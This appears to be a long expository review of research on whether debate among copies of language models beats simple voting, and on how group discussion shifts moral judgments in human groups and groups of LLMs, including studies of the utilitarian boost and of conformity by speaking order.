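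Choi and colleagues found that copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on average by voting on their first answers than by debating. The same was true of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on the same seven sets of questions, which include arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. A single copy of Llama averaged 62 per cent, while several copies averaged 69 per cent after two rounds of debate and 72 per cent by voting. Debates of three or five rounds did slightly worse than those of two, averaging 68 per cent.

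Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses these results to split the apparent gain from debate into two parts. Across both models, a single copy averaged 67.0 per cent, a vote 74.7 and a two-round debate 71.5. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would credit debate with a gain of 4.5 points. But the vote had already gained 7.6 points before the copies read anything, and debate then lost 3.1 of them. (These differences come from the unrounded scores.)

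Much of the loss comes from one set of 100 arithmetic problems, on which Qwen scored 99 per cent by voting and 76 per cent after two rounds of debate. On the other six sets, Qwen scored about 73 per cent with either method. With Llama, voting is still about 2.5 points ahead of debate when the arithmetic is excluded. So it is fairer to say that debate rarely improves on a vote than that it usually does much worse.

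The method researchers use to extract answers can also change whether the vote or debate scores higher. Language models write out their reasoning, so a program has to find the final answer in the text. When Choi and colleagues told the models to put their answers in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems and debate scored 88.7. With Du and colleagues' extraction method, the vote scored 67.0 and debate 75.3. Some of the early enthusiasm for debate may therefore come from a program that misread answers more often before the debate than after it.

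### Why counting answers changes nothing on average

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They suppose that a copy of a model has a weight for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. If the weights are 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, the copy is right with probability 3/5. When it reads a set of answers, it adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

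The derivation then takes four steps:

1. Let α be the weight on the right answer and A the total of all the weights, so that the copy is right with probability p = α/A.
2. The copy reads N answers, including its own. All the copies have the same weights, so each answer is right with probability p, and the expected number of right answers is Np.
3. The weight on the right answer therefore becomes α + Np on average, and the total becomes A + N.
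4. The expected new probability is (α + Np)/(A + N). Since α = Ap, this equals p(A + N)/(A + N), which is p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. In the example, five copies give three right answers on average, so the weights become 6 and 4, and the probability stays at 0.6. If four copies are right, the probability rises to 0.7, and if only two are, it falls to 0.5. Over many debates, these lucky and unlucky starts cancel out.

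Voting after the debate is slightly less accurate than voting before it, because all five copies have read the same answers and chance shifts their own answers in the same direction. In this example, a majority of the five is right 68.3 per cent of the time before the round and 66.7 per cent after it, though each copy is as accurate as before. Burdea and Woon's students lost much more of the benefit of voting for the same reason.

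The proof assumes that each copy is, on average, as likely to be right as the copies it reads. This holds for identical copies that all read one another, but it can fail when each copy reads only its neighbours. The proof also assumes that a copy counts answers and ignores the reasons for them, so an answer supported by a mathematical proof gets the same weight as a guess. That is a large assumption because it rules out persuasion by argument. The theorem describes debaters that only count answers, and we need experiments to learn whether language models do more than this.

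The experiments partly support the martingale prediction, that a round of argument leaves expected accuracy unchanged. Over five rounds, the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly level on most sets of questions. But Qwen's fell from 49 to 40 per cent on formal logic and Llama's rose from 63 to 70 per cent on arithmetic after a single round, and neither change seems to fit the prediction.

This result connects to the threshold formula, which treats a and b as fixed. Suppose instead that a member copies a randomly chosen colleague with probability c. A wrong member is then corrected with probability cp, and a right member is misled with probability c(1 − p). The gain, (1 − p)cp, equals the loss, pc(1 − p), for any p. Argument therefore improves the members' accuracy only if right members are more persuasive than their numbers alone would make them.

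When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop copies from abandoning right answers, Qwen's average after two rounds rose from 73 to about 82 per cent. Nobody could do this in practice. They also tried two rules that don't need the answer key. Under one, a copy keeps its answer if it agrees with the majority, and under the other, a copy sometimes adopts the majority's answer. Each rule raised the average to about 76 per cent, but a vote without any debate scored 77.

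### An audit of nine studies

Choi and colleagues' experiment might be unusual, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined it along with eight other studies, covering 516 ways of running a group of models. The audit accepts that discussion helps only if the group outscores a method that uses at least as much computation, but a method that uses less computation and scores at least as well is enough to show that discussion doesn't help.

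A fair opponent for a debate needs more votes than one might expect, because the copies spend computation on reading as well as writing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent answers that cost as much as a debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here K is the number of copies and T is the number of rounds, counting the first answers. The last term is the computation used for reading, and r is the answer's share of all the text a model processes in one attempt, including the question. If r is 0.5, five copies debating for three rounds use as much computation as 35 independent answers. So if a debate beats a vote of five, that isn't yet evidence of a coordination gain. But when a vote of five beats the debate, as it usually did in Choi and colleagues' experiment, extra computation can't be the reason, because the vote used less.

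| Groups compared with | Average difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A single pass | −3.2 |
| Several independent answers, cost not matched | −5.1 |
| A method with a matched budget or limit | −1.2 |
| The last two kinds together | −4.2 |

Five of the studies reported both a single pass and a vote or similar combination of independent answers. In these studies, the group beat the single pass in 123 cases, but in 53 of those it did not beat the combined independent answers. The figure of 53 overstates how much the choice of baseline matters, because the group's lead over the single pass was clearly larger than chance in only 15 of those cases.

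We can't infer from the average of −4.2 points what a typical group of models would gain or lose. *PACE* is a preprint by a single author, who chose the first five studies without a systematic search. Six of its nine studies were sceptical tests of whether such groups help, and one study supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. Choi and colleagues' study is also one of the nine, so *PACE* doesn't independently confirm it. The comparison with matched budgets, which best isolates the effect of discussion, shows a much smaller deficit but comes from only two studies.

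Even so, the audit gives good reason to doubt gains that researchers measure only against a single pass. One method was 8.9 points ahead of the baselines in the paper that introduced it, but 2.4 points behind in a later audit. Another gain appeared when each chain of reasoning could use only 100 tokens (short pieces of text), but the group fell 1 to 4 points behind when the limit was 500 or more. Groups may help when models have very few tokens for reasoning, but giving one model more tokens may help just as much.

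### A placebo for debate

A model in a debate gets another chance to answer and a longer text to read, and either could change its answer even if the other models' arguments are worthless. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi controls for this with a placebo, as medical researchers do. The placebo debate replaces each message from another copy of the model with a message about a different question, which a program cuts or repeats to match the original length. If arguments matter, real debate should beat the placebo debate.

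Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds, and all of them had the same information.

| Method | Per cent correct |
|---|---|
| Vote of independent answers, at most the same cost | 58.1 |
| Debate | 56.7 |
| Placebo debate | 55.0 |

Debate beat the placebo by about four questions out of 250. This model apparently gained almost nothing from what the other copies wrote about the question, though a test this size could miss a small benefit. Debate scored 1.5 points below the vote, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.5 points below to 3.5 above, which rules out a large advantage for debate but not a small one.

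Debate did change how often the copies agreed. After debating, they were unanimous but wrong on 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five independent answers. Someone who treats unanimity as a sign that an answer is correct would therefore be misled much more often after a debate.

A small open model is a poor test of what argument can do, since recognising a good argument takes some ability. Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker than the leading models of 2026, which may be better at finding the flaw in another copy's reasoning. They may also have less to gain, as the threshold formula suggests for any group that is already right most of the time. (A second experiment, in which each copy saw only part of the evidence, tests the pooling of facts rather than argument.)

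### Better conditions for debate

Mixing different models is an obvious way to escape the martingale argument, which depends on debaters being alike, but different opinions alone are not enough. In Choi and colleagues' framework, if the members all read one another and are equally set in their views, the group's average belief in the right answer still does not change in expectation.

Argument can raise the members' average accuracy when those who are more often right are also harder to move. Suppose one model is right with probability 0.9 and its weights on the possible answers total 10, while another is right with probability 0.3 and its weights total 2. A larger total makes a model harder to move, because each answer it reads adds only 1 to that answer's weight. Each model reads both answers, of which 1.2 are right on average. The first model's expected accuracy falls to 0.85 ((9 + 1.2)/12),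 and the second's rises to 0.45 ((0.6 + 1.2)/4), so their average rises from 0.60 to 0.65. If the weaker model had the larger total instead, the average would fall to 0.55.

The same is true of letting members share how confident they are. This helps when confidence tracks accuracy, but otherwise it can do harm, as it did in the pairs where one member followed a confident partner to a wrong answer. A group therefore needs some evidence that its confident members are more likely to be right, such as a record of their earlier answers. Unanimity after a debate is poor evidence, because Llama's copies often agreed on a wrong answer.

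Results for varied groups are mixed. Pappu and colleagues' teams of four different models did better with discussion than with voting, though worse than their best member. Choi and colleagues assigned roles such as doctor, psychologist and programmer to copies of Qwen. On medical questions, debate scored 84.2 per cent and voting 82.4, a difference of five questions out of 272. On school mathematics, with a different set of roles, the best debate scored 89.0 per cent and voting 93.7. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi paired Llama with a Qwen model, the models' errors became clearly less correlated, but voting accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

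Another option is to give the group an outside check on its claims. Suppose a program tests every proposed change of answer, and accepts 90 per cent of changes from wrong to right but only 20 per cent of changes from right to wrong. With the earlier values of 0.3 and 0.1, a becomes 0.27 and b becomes 0.02, and the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.93. This approach suits computer code because a program can run it. In a test on 80 coding problems with the evidence split among the debaters, debate with such a check beat placebo debate by 8.7 points, but the interval ran from −1.3 to 18.8. A single model might also improve with the same checking program, so a fair comparison would give the program to both.

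In debate before a judge, two well-informed debaters defend opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. The debaters do not need to persuade each other. AI safety researchers have proposed this since 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, so the judge can reach a right answer that she could not have found alone. Because its purpose is to help the judge, this kind of debate could succeed without beating a vote among the debaters. The natural comparisons are with the judge's answer before the debate and her answer after hearing only one side.

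Some evidence from human judges supports this. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment in which Stanovich and West gave people reasoning problems, then showed them one argument for the standard answer and one against. On most problems, more people moved towards the standard answer than away from it. But the experimenters wrote both arguments, and may have found it harder to write a good one for an answer they thought was wrong. A skilled debater who wants to win would be a harder test. *DeliberationBench* can't settle the question for language models, because Kaushal and Singh did not report accuracy.

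### What carries over to moral questions

Argument has succeeded mainly on problems where a person who is right can show the others that they are wrong. Psychologists call these intellective tasks and contrast them with judgmental tasks, where there is no agreed way to prove an answer. Trouche and colleagues note that on judgmental tasks people tend to give more weight to confident opinions. If moral disputes are judgmental tasks, a committee may follow its most confident member, whose confidence may have little to do with whether she is right.

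The threshold formula also becomes ambiguous when people disagree about the right answer, because they then disagree about which changes of mind are corrections and which are errors. Suppose 60 per cent of a large ethics committee would tell the mother her diagnosis. After discussion, 30 per cent of those who would keep it from her change their minds, as do 10 per cent of those who would tell her, so support for telling her rises to 66 per cent. Discussion has raised the members' accuracy from 60 to 66 per cent if telling her is right, but lowered it from 40 to 34 per cent if keeping it from her is right.

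The placebo control still works without an answer key. If models change their moral verdicts as much after reading messages about an unrelated dilemma as after reading arguments about the one in front of them, the arguments probably did not cause the change. If the real arguments change verdicts more, they made a difference, but we still don't know whether the verdicts improved.

Some errors in a moral argument, such as a factual mistake or an inconsistency between two verdicts, can be demonstrated as clearly as the solution to the selection task. A committee member who notices one may well convince the others. But once the committee has corrected these errors, someone may still think that sparing the mother a second depression matters more than telling her the truth, and no one on the committee can prove that view wrong with the same kind of demonstration.

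## How discussion changes moral verdicts

People often agree on moral questions even though nobody can prove an answer. The committee member who fears a second depression and the one who cares most about honesty may still agree on a recommendation. To study how this happens, experimenters record people's verdicts before and after a discussion, and more recently they have done the same with language models. Comparing the verdicts shows how they changed, but it is much harder to measure whether they improved.

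### Agreement in groups of three

Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, tested audiences at two public events. In Buenos Aires, 3,288 people heard four short stories and rated, from 0 to 10, how acceptable the characters' behaviour was and how confident they were in that rating. In one story, parents smother their crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill the family. The others concerned an abortion at 20 weeks, a brother and sister who have sex once using contraception, and researchers who delete a seemingly self-aware program after it asks them not to. People then formed groups of three and had two minutes per story to agree on a rating, or to write an X if they couldn't, before rating the stories alone again. In Vancouver, 582 people completed the first two stages with two stories.

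Opinion was sharply divided, with between 34 and 56 per cent of people choosing either 0 or 10, depending on the story. Yet roughly 73 per cent of the group debates in Buenos Aires ended in agreement, judging by the number of revised ratings from each kind of group, although the speakers had said there was no advantage in agreeing.

Groups whose first ratings were close together agreed more often. For the same distance between the extremes, groups also agreed more often when the third person was halfway between them. A group that started at 0, 5 and 10 was more likely to agree than one that started at 0, 9 and 10, even though the people at 9 and 10 could have put pressure on the person at 0. Agreement was also more likely when the people at the extremes were unsure and the person in the middle was confident. Confident people in the middle are not especially rare, since 29 per cent of those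 who chose a rating of 5 put their confidence at 8 or more.

The person whose initial rating was in the middle also had the most influence on the group's agreed rating, more than they would have in a simple or confidence-weighted average. This can make a group either more moderate or more extreme. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3, and agreeing on a rating close to 9 takes them further from the midpoint of the scale. A group's average rating became more extreme in 41 per cent of debates and less extreme in 43 per cent, though the moderating shifts were larger.

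Navajas and colleagues think that the person in the middle acts as a mediator who can see the merits of both extremes. But their evidence is ratings on paper, not conversations, and a group could reach the same result by voting. If the members vote on whether to raise or lower a proposed rating, the middle person's rating is the one no majority will want to change. However, voting would not explain why this person's confidence matters, or why people at opposite extremes influenced each other's private ratings afterwards, which they did only in groups that had agreed.

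Answering a second time does not explain most of this change. When 98 students rated the same stories twice, with a quiz about city populations in between, 13 per cent of those with extreme ratings changed them, compared with 46 per cent after a discussion.

| Average rating, Buenos Aires | Before | Agreed by groups | Alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings have sex | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Parents smother the baby | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
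| Abortion at 20 weeks | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Researchers delete the program | 6.6 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

The middle column leaves out groups that failed to agree, so the fairest comparison is between the other two. People became slightly more willing to accept killing the baby to save the family. They also became more willing to accept what the siblings did, which sacrificed nobody, and slightly less willing to accept the abortion. Some of the rise in the low ratings would probably have happened without discussion, because the ratings of students who rated the stories twice also tended to move towards the middle of the scale.

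### The utilitarian boost in people

The story about the baby is a sacrificial dilemma, in which someone can harm one person to save several. In *Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, Gawronski, Ng and Dale give the trolley problem as the traditional example: a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Several experiments have found that people become more willing to accept harm to a few for the benefit of more people after discussing such dilemmas in a group. This shift is called the utilitarian boost.

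Curseu, Fodor and colleagues (2020), in *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, had 221 people decide ten dilemmas alone and then in small groups. The groups were more utilitarian than their average member but less utilitarian than their most utilitarian member. This can happen without anyone changing their mind because, as Condorcet's formula shows, if each member leans towards the utilitarian option, a majority vote will choose it more often than the members do individually. To tell whether discussion changed minds, a researcher needs to compare the group's verdict with a vote on its members' first answers, and to ask the members again in private.

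*Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) describes two experiments that did ask participants again. Keshmirian published the experiments the following year with Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami. In each scenario, a character breaks a moral rule to bring about a greater benefit for others. In one, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany but keeps quiet to save a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs. Participants rated the character's decision from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable).

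For the first experiment, 73 people in 16 groups of four or five rated 16 scenarios alone. Each group then discussed eight of them for up to three minutes each and agreed on a rating, and finally everyone rated all 16 alone again. Keshmirian had three predictions to compare:

- If people use moral talk to show off their virtue, groups should be less utilitarian than individuals, because people tend to trust those who stick to rules.
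- If discussion gives people better reasons, groups should be more utilitarian, and members should still be so when they answer alone afterwards.
- If company makes breaking a rule less stressful, groups should be more utilitarian, but the effect should disappear when members are alone again.

The groups' ratings were more utilitarian than the private ratings their members gave before and after the discussion. The members' average private ratings hardly changed, on either the discussed or the undiscussed scenarios. Majority voting is an unlikely explanation for the groups' higher ratings. It would exaggerate each group's initial leaning, but the average first rating for the discussed scenarios was 3.99, almost exactly the midpoint, so this would not obviously raise the average.

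The result fits the stress explanation, which Keshmirian tested more directly in a second experiment, held by video call with 70 people. She chose eight of the earlier scenarios, partly because they had shown large effects. The average rating rose from 3.87 before discussion to 4.11 in the groups, then fell to 4.01 when people answered alone afterwards. The rise was statistically significant, but the fall was not. More than half of the rise remained, so this experiment gives little support to the claim that the boost is temporary.

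The anxiety scores also fit the stress explanation poorly. People were less anxious after the group stage than after their first ratings, as Keshmirian predicted, but they were least anxious after their final private ratings. If low anxiety makes people more utilitarian, the final ratings should have been the most utilitarian, and they weren't. People might also have relaxed because they got used to the dilemmas, and the experiment had no comparison group that rated the dilemmas repeatedly without discussion.

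Keshmirian concludes that people went along with the group without changing their own opinions. But a stable average does not show that individual opinions stayed the same, because some members could have become more utilitarian while others became less so. In Buenos Aires, average ratings moved by less than a point, although nearly half of the people at the extremes changed their answers.

She also asked people to rate only the decision to break the rule, so her results could reflect either a shift towards utilitarianism or a general willingness to call things acceptable. Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues* reports two preregistered studies that separate these explanations by having people rate both options in ten dilemmas, for how acceptable each was and how far morality required it. After discussion, groups rated both options as more acceptable and less required. This is evidence against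 the utilitarian boost and in favour of a compromise that nobody has to object to. The hospital committee could reach such a compromise by deciding that the doctors may tell the mother or wait, and that neither is required.

If Germar is right, the groups that excused the journalist might have been just as willing to excuse her for publishing. He also found that group judgments moved further toward the initial majority and that people's later private judgments changed. His conference abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it cannot settle whether he is right, but future studies of the boost should include questions about both options.

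### Consequences, rules and reluctance to act

Even if groups do accept more sacrifices, they may have different reasons for it. They may care more about the outcome, care less about the rule, or be less reluctant to do something rather than nothing. The standard dilemmas cannot separate these because the rule always forbids the act and the act always does more good than harm. Psychologists have developed the CNI model to tell them apart. It assumes that a person decides as follows:

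1. With probability C, she does whatever has the best consequences.
2. Otherwise, with probability N, she does what the moral norm says.
3. If neither settles it, she does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

When the norm forbids an act that would do more good than harm, the probability that she acts is therefore C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). If C is 0.2 and both N and I are 0.5, the probability is 0.40. It rises to 0.55 if C increases to 0.4, but also if either N or I falls to 0.125, so the researcher needs other kinds of dilemma to tell which of the three changed.

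| Invented example: per cent who act | At first | Higher C | Lower N | Lower I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids it, more good than harm | 40 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Norm forbids it, more harm than good | 20 | 15 | 35 | 35 |
| Norm requires it, more good than harm | 80 | 85 | 65 | 95 |
| Norm requires it, more harm than good | 60 | 45 | 45 | 75 |

In the top row, all three changes look like a utilitarian boost. In the second row, people who have lost respect for the norm break it more often, even when this does harm, while people who care more about consequences break it less often.

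Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, used this kind of modelling to compare groups with individuals. Groups were more sensitive to consequences, but the study found no difference in sensitivity to norms or in general reluctance to act. This counts against the idea that people in groups simply feel freer to break rules, although failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one.

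The groups also seem to have done more than give people extra time to think. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made individuals more sensitive to norms but no more sensitive to consequences. Discussion may expose people to consequences they had overlooked, or it may favour arguments that are easy to state, such as five lives against one. Only the first effect would count as an improvement under almost any moral view.

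Discussion can also move people towards principles other than maximising total benefit. In an experiment by Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda (2021), cited in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, people who discussed how to divide limited resources shifted towards helping whoever was worst off. A utilitarian would sometimes approve of this, but helping the worst off is a different principle from maximising the total.

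### Groups made from one model

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* tested whether language models show the same boost. Its six models were GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ, all released between September 2024 and April 2025. Each group consisted of two or three copies of the same model, so the experiment tested how discussion affects a single moral outlook rather than the different outlooks found in a mixed committee.

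In groups, the models became more accepting of sacrifice in personal dilemmas, where someone directly harms the victim, such as by pushing one person to their death to save five others. The odds of a rating above any given point on the seven-point scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups as alone (a log-odds effect of 0.594). If a model working alone rates an act at 5 or above half the time, a member of a group would do so about 64 per cent of the time. The models showed no significant change in impersonal dilemmas, where the harm is indirect, as when someone flips a switch.

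Among the models compared, Gemma 3 had the largest boost (1.65) and GPT-4.1 the smallest (0.57). GPT-4.1's boost was significant only in groups of three. Overall, pairs and groups of three did not differ reliably.

The explanation for the boost is much less clear. The paper reports that, across all the models, groups became more impartial, meaning more willing to count strangers' interests equally with those of people close to them. But taken individually, none of the six models became significantly more impartial, and three became significantly less so. Five became significantly more willing to use harm as a means to a good outcome. These results suggest that the boost comes from a weaker objection to causing harm rather than from greater impartiality.

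The paper also used dilemmas designed for the CNI model. With all six models combined, there was a significant shift only in dilemmas where acting both does the most good and respects the norm. The paper attributes this to groups being more sensitive to consequences, as human groups are. However, greater sensitivity to consequences should have its largest effect where the norm forbids a beneficial act, as the top row of the invented example shows. A lower reluctance to act could also produce a shift where the norm supports acting. The result was only just significant (p = 0.045), so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

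The effect of discussion differed between models. GPT-4.1 shifted only where breaking a norm would do the most good. Groups of Llama 3.3 also became more accepting of such acts, but according to the paper, they became more favourable to decisions with the worst overall outcomes as well, which greater concern for consequences can't explain.

An experiment with copies of one model can rule out a common explanation for changed verdicts in human groups, that members learn from colleagues who know different things. But the copies answered over several rounds and read much more text than a model working alone. A placebo debate, with messages about an unrelated question, would show whether the arguments caused the shift. Another control would be to let one copy reconsider its own answer six times.

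### Simultaneous and sequential replies

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate one another. They describe these models as already outdated, and none is a reasoning model, so newer models may behave differently.

The models assigned blame in 1,000 conflicts from the "Am I the Asshole?" forum. From 3,272 posts from early 2025, the researchers picked those that had divided human readers most. The models could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The researchers told them to put finding the correct verdict first and not to change their answers just to agree. A debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

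In the simultaneous version, two models answered without seeing each other's verdicts. If they disagreed, each read the other's answer and both replied again at the same time. GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict, while the others often did.

| Model and opponent | Changed its verdict, all dilemmas (%) | Changed its verdict when the two disagreed at first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 against Claude | 3.1 | 9 |
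| Claude against GPT-4.1 | 28.2 | 83 |
| GPT-4.1 against Gemini | 0.6 | 1 |
| Gemini against GPT-4.1 | 41.2 | 89 |
| Claude against Gemini | 34.1 | about 70 |
| Gemini against Claude | 33.3 | about 70 |

The last column gives each model's changes of verdict as a share of the dilemmas on which the two models initially disagreed, because debates that began in agreement ended at once. The debates with GPT-4.1 were one-sided. When Gemini and GPT-4.1 disagreed, Gemini changed its verdict nearly nine times in ten, while GPT-4.1 changed its verdict six times in the whole experiment.

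In the sequential version, one model answered first, and the next read that answer before giving its own. When Claude answered first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it straight away nearly 90 per cent of the time, although the two had agreed on only 66 per cent of dilemmas when they answered separately. So GPT-4.1 seems to have followed Claude on roughly 70 per cent of the dilemmas where they would otherwise have disagreed, compared with 9 per cent when it had already given a verdict. This makes it doubtful that GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdicts because it had the best arguments, or because it was unresponsive to other models' arguments.

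When GPT-4.1 answered first, Claude immediately agreed with it about 40 per cent of the time, less often than when the two answered independently. Gemini and GPT-4.1 each usually agreed with whichever model had answered before it.

### Inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen separate two tendencies that could produce these patterns. Inertia is a model's tendency to repeat its own previous verdict, and conformity is its tendency to give a verdict that other models have already given. Their statistical model gives each possible verdict v a score:

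score(v) = model's general preference for v + how well v suits the dilemma + α × (1 if the model gave v last round, otherwise 0) + γ₁ × (times v appeared in earlier rounds) + γ₂ × (times v has appeared so far in this round)

The probability of each verdict is proportional to e raised to its score. In the score, α measures inertia, γ₁ measures conformity to earlier rounds, and γ₂ measures conformity to the current round. Raising e to the power of any of these coefficients gives an odds ratio. Inertia had an odds ratio of 8.31 for GPT-4.1, which means that giving a verdict in one round multiplied the model's odds of giving the same verdict in the next round by that amount.

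To see what the ratios mean, suppose a model would otherwise give a certain verdict 20 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. The table shows how each influence would change this, with the odds ratio in brackets.

| Chance of giving the verdict (%) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave it last round | 68 (8.31) | 52 (4.39) | 41 (2.76) |
| Another model has just given it this round | 70 (9.20) | 20 (1.03) | 57 (5.21) |
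| It appeared once in an earlier round | 25 (1.30) | 27 (1.47) | 20 (0.99) |

GPT-4.1 was therefore the most stubborn model when it answered before seeing another model's verdict, and the most conformist when it answered after. Claude hardly conformed within a round, though it gave some weight to what it had read in earlier ones. Fitting more complicated versions of the formula changed the exact ratios, but the relative differences between the models largely remained.

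The two tendencies do not always go together. DeepSeek-V3.2, which the researchers tested separately, was about as inert as GPT-4.1 but less likely to repeat a verdict that another model had just given. A model that changes its verdict frequently can also fail to reach agreement. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model tested, changed its verdict more than any other but still failed to agree with its opponents in 28 to 31 per cent of debates. It changed its verdict in about a fifth of those failed debates, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for other models.

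When three models debated, they agreed on nearly every dilemma, but the order in which they spoke affected their verdicts. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude last, they cleared the poster of blame in over 70 per cent of dilemmas. This effect disappeared when Claude went second. The verdict someone gets on a quarrel could therefore depend on the order a programmer chose for the models.

The instructions affected verdicts even before the models began their discussion. Working alone, Gemini cleared the poster and blamed the other party in about 27 per cent of dilemmas. When told that it was taking part in a debate, it did so in about 51 per cent of its opening answers. GPT-4.1 and Claude changed much less. Anyone who compared Gemini's solitary verdicts only with its verdicts after a debate would have mistaken this effect of the instructions for an effect of discussion. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian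 Than One* also compares models working alone with models that know they are in a group, so a comparison with the opening answers of the models in the group would help there too.

The researchers ran each debate only once, so they cannot say how often the same dilemma would get a different verdict by chance. But chance alone could hardly produce such large differences across 1,000 dilemmas.

### Values and assigned outlooks

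A change of verdict is more impressive if the models also come to share reasons. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each answer with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. The overlap between the two models' values rose by 30 to 60 per cent in debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, but by only 6 to 17 per cent in debates that never reached agreement.

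GPT-4.1 appealed more to autonomy and personal boundaries, while Claude and Gemini appealed more to empathy and constructive dialogue. After changing their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often appealed to the values that GPT-4.1 had used. GPT-4.1's reasons may have persuaded them, or they may have adopted its verdict for some other reason and then looked for a justification. The value labels are also rough, since a human judge and the labelling model typically agreed on only three or four values out of five.

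*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave models personas with different moral profiles to study how they persuade one another. This comes closer to testing a group of partial perspectives than a debate between identical copies does. However, a model may adopt the vocabulary of its assigned outlook without its judgments changing.

When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told models to emphasise empathy and understanding, the models appealed to this value more often, but the number of rounds and the rate at which they changed their verdicts stayed largely the same. In debates between GPT-4.1 and Claude, the share of messages appealing to the value rose from 26 to 49 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 30 to 40 per cent for Claude. Every model received the same value, so these results don't show what would happen if one model had to argue for duty and another for the best outcome. Still,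 a researcher who assigns profiles should check that they change the verdicts in the opening round, before any debate begins.

Instructions about how to debate had a clearer effect. When the researchers told the models to give agreement as much weight as correctness, all three changed their verdicts more often. When the researchers told them to focus on convincing their opponents, they changed their verdicts less often, and the share of debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 that ended without agreement rose from 9 to 18 per cent. GPT-4.1 still changed its verdicts least often under both sets of instructions.

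### What a change of verdict can prove

Discussion may produce the utilitarian boost by removing a bias. The psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that people's objections to sacrificing one person depend partly on whether the killer uses personal force, which he considers morally irrelevant. If he is right, the groups of language models that became more accepting of such sacrifices only in personal dilemmas may have been correcting a mistake. Someone who thinks pushing a person to their death is morally worse than killing them by flipping a switch will see the change as a mistake.

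A researcher could test the effect of discussion without assuming the answer to the moral question by varying details that both sides consider irrelevant, such as the order in which people hear two cases. If these details affected groups' verdicts less than they affected the votes of separate individuals, that would be good evidence that discussion removes bias. The evidence would be stronger if members kept their new verdicts in private and could explain what they had overlooked. Agreement between several groups would not be enough, because they could all share the same bias.

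Alternatively, discussion may weaken a sound constraint. People may accept harm more readily in a group because nobody feels fully responsible for it. Keshmirian reviews studies in which people lied more in groups and said this was because they felt less responsible. If feeling less responsible also causes the boost, the boost should shrink when each member has to sign the verdict and defend it to the person it harms. Groups should also become more willing to break a rule when doing so causes more harm than good. Rokosz and colleagues' results count against this for people, but the behaviour of Llama 3.3 suggests it may be true of some models.

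A group that breaks rules only for good consequences may still be weakening a constraint it ought to keep. A deontologist thinks a rule against killing matters most when breaking it would be useful. She could accept all of Rokosz and colleagues' findings and still conclude that the groups reasoned worse than their members. The modelling shows what changed in people's judgments, but not how much weight consequences deserve.

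The remaining possibility is that the procedure determines the verdict. The evidence for this is strongest in language models, where GPT-4.1 went from the least flexible debater to the most conformist when it had to answer second. The human experiments are less clear. The three-person groups in Buenos Aires gave extra weight to whoever held the middle view, so the same person could have had more or less influence depending on where the other two stood. But the experimenters did not vary the speaking order.

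Researchers could test whether speaking order affects a committee's recommendation by giving the same case to many committees and choosing at random who speaks first. If committees usually recommended telling the mother when the nurse spoke first, and waiting when the social worker did, then how she was treated would depend on the speaking order. If the recommendation stayed the same, the committees might still be wrong, but not because of who spoke first.

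## Pooling facts that are split among the reasoners

The people and language models in these experiments all read the same dilemmas, so nobody could tell the others a new fact about the case. Members of a real committee usually know different things. In the hospital case, only the nurse has heard the mother ask about her test results, and only the social worker knows about her earlier depression. A committee that pools such facts may reach an answer that no member could have reached alone. Psychologists call a task a hidden profile when a group can find the best answer only by pooling what its members know.

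### An answer that no two members can see

Suppose the mother's file records whether she wants to hear bad news as a 1 or a 0. Half of the hospital's forms used the codes the other way round, and a clerk copying the files reversed half of the codes by mistake. One committee member knows the code in her file, another knows which type of form she filled in, and a third knows whether the clerk reversed her code. Each fact is equally likely to go either way, and none depends on the others.

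The member who knows the code has learned nothing about the mother's wishes, because the code is as likely to be reversed as not. Two members together do no better. They might know that the code is 1 and that her form was the normal type. She then wants to be told if the clerk left her code alone and doesn't if he reversed it, so they still have to guess. All three together know the answer for certain.

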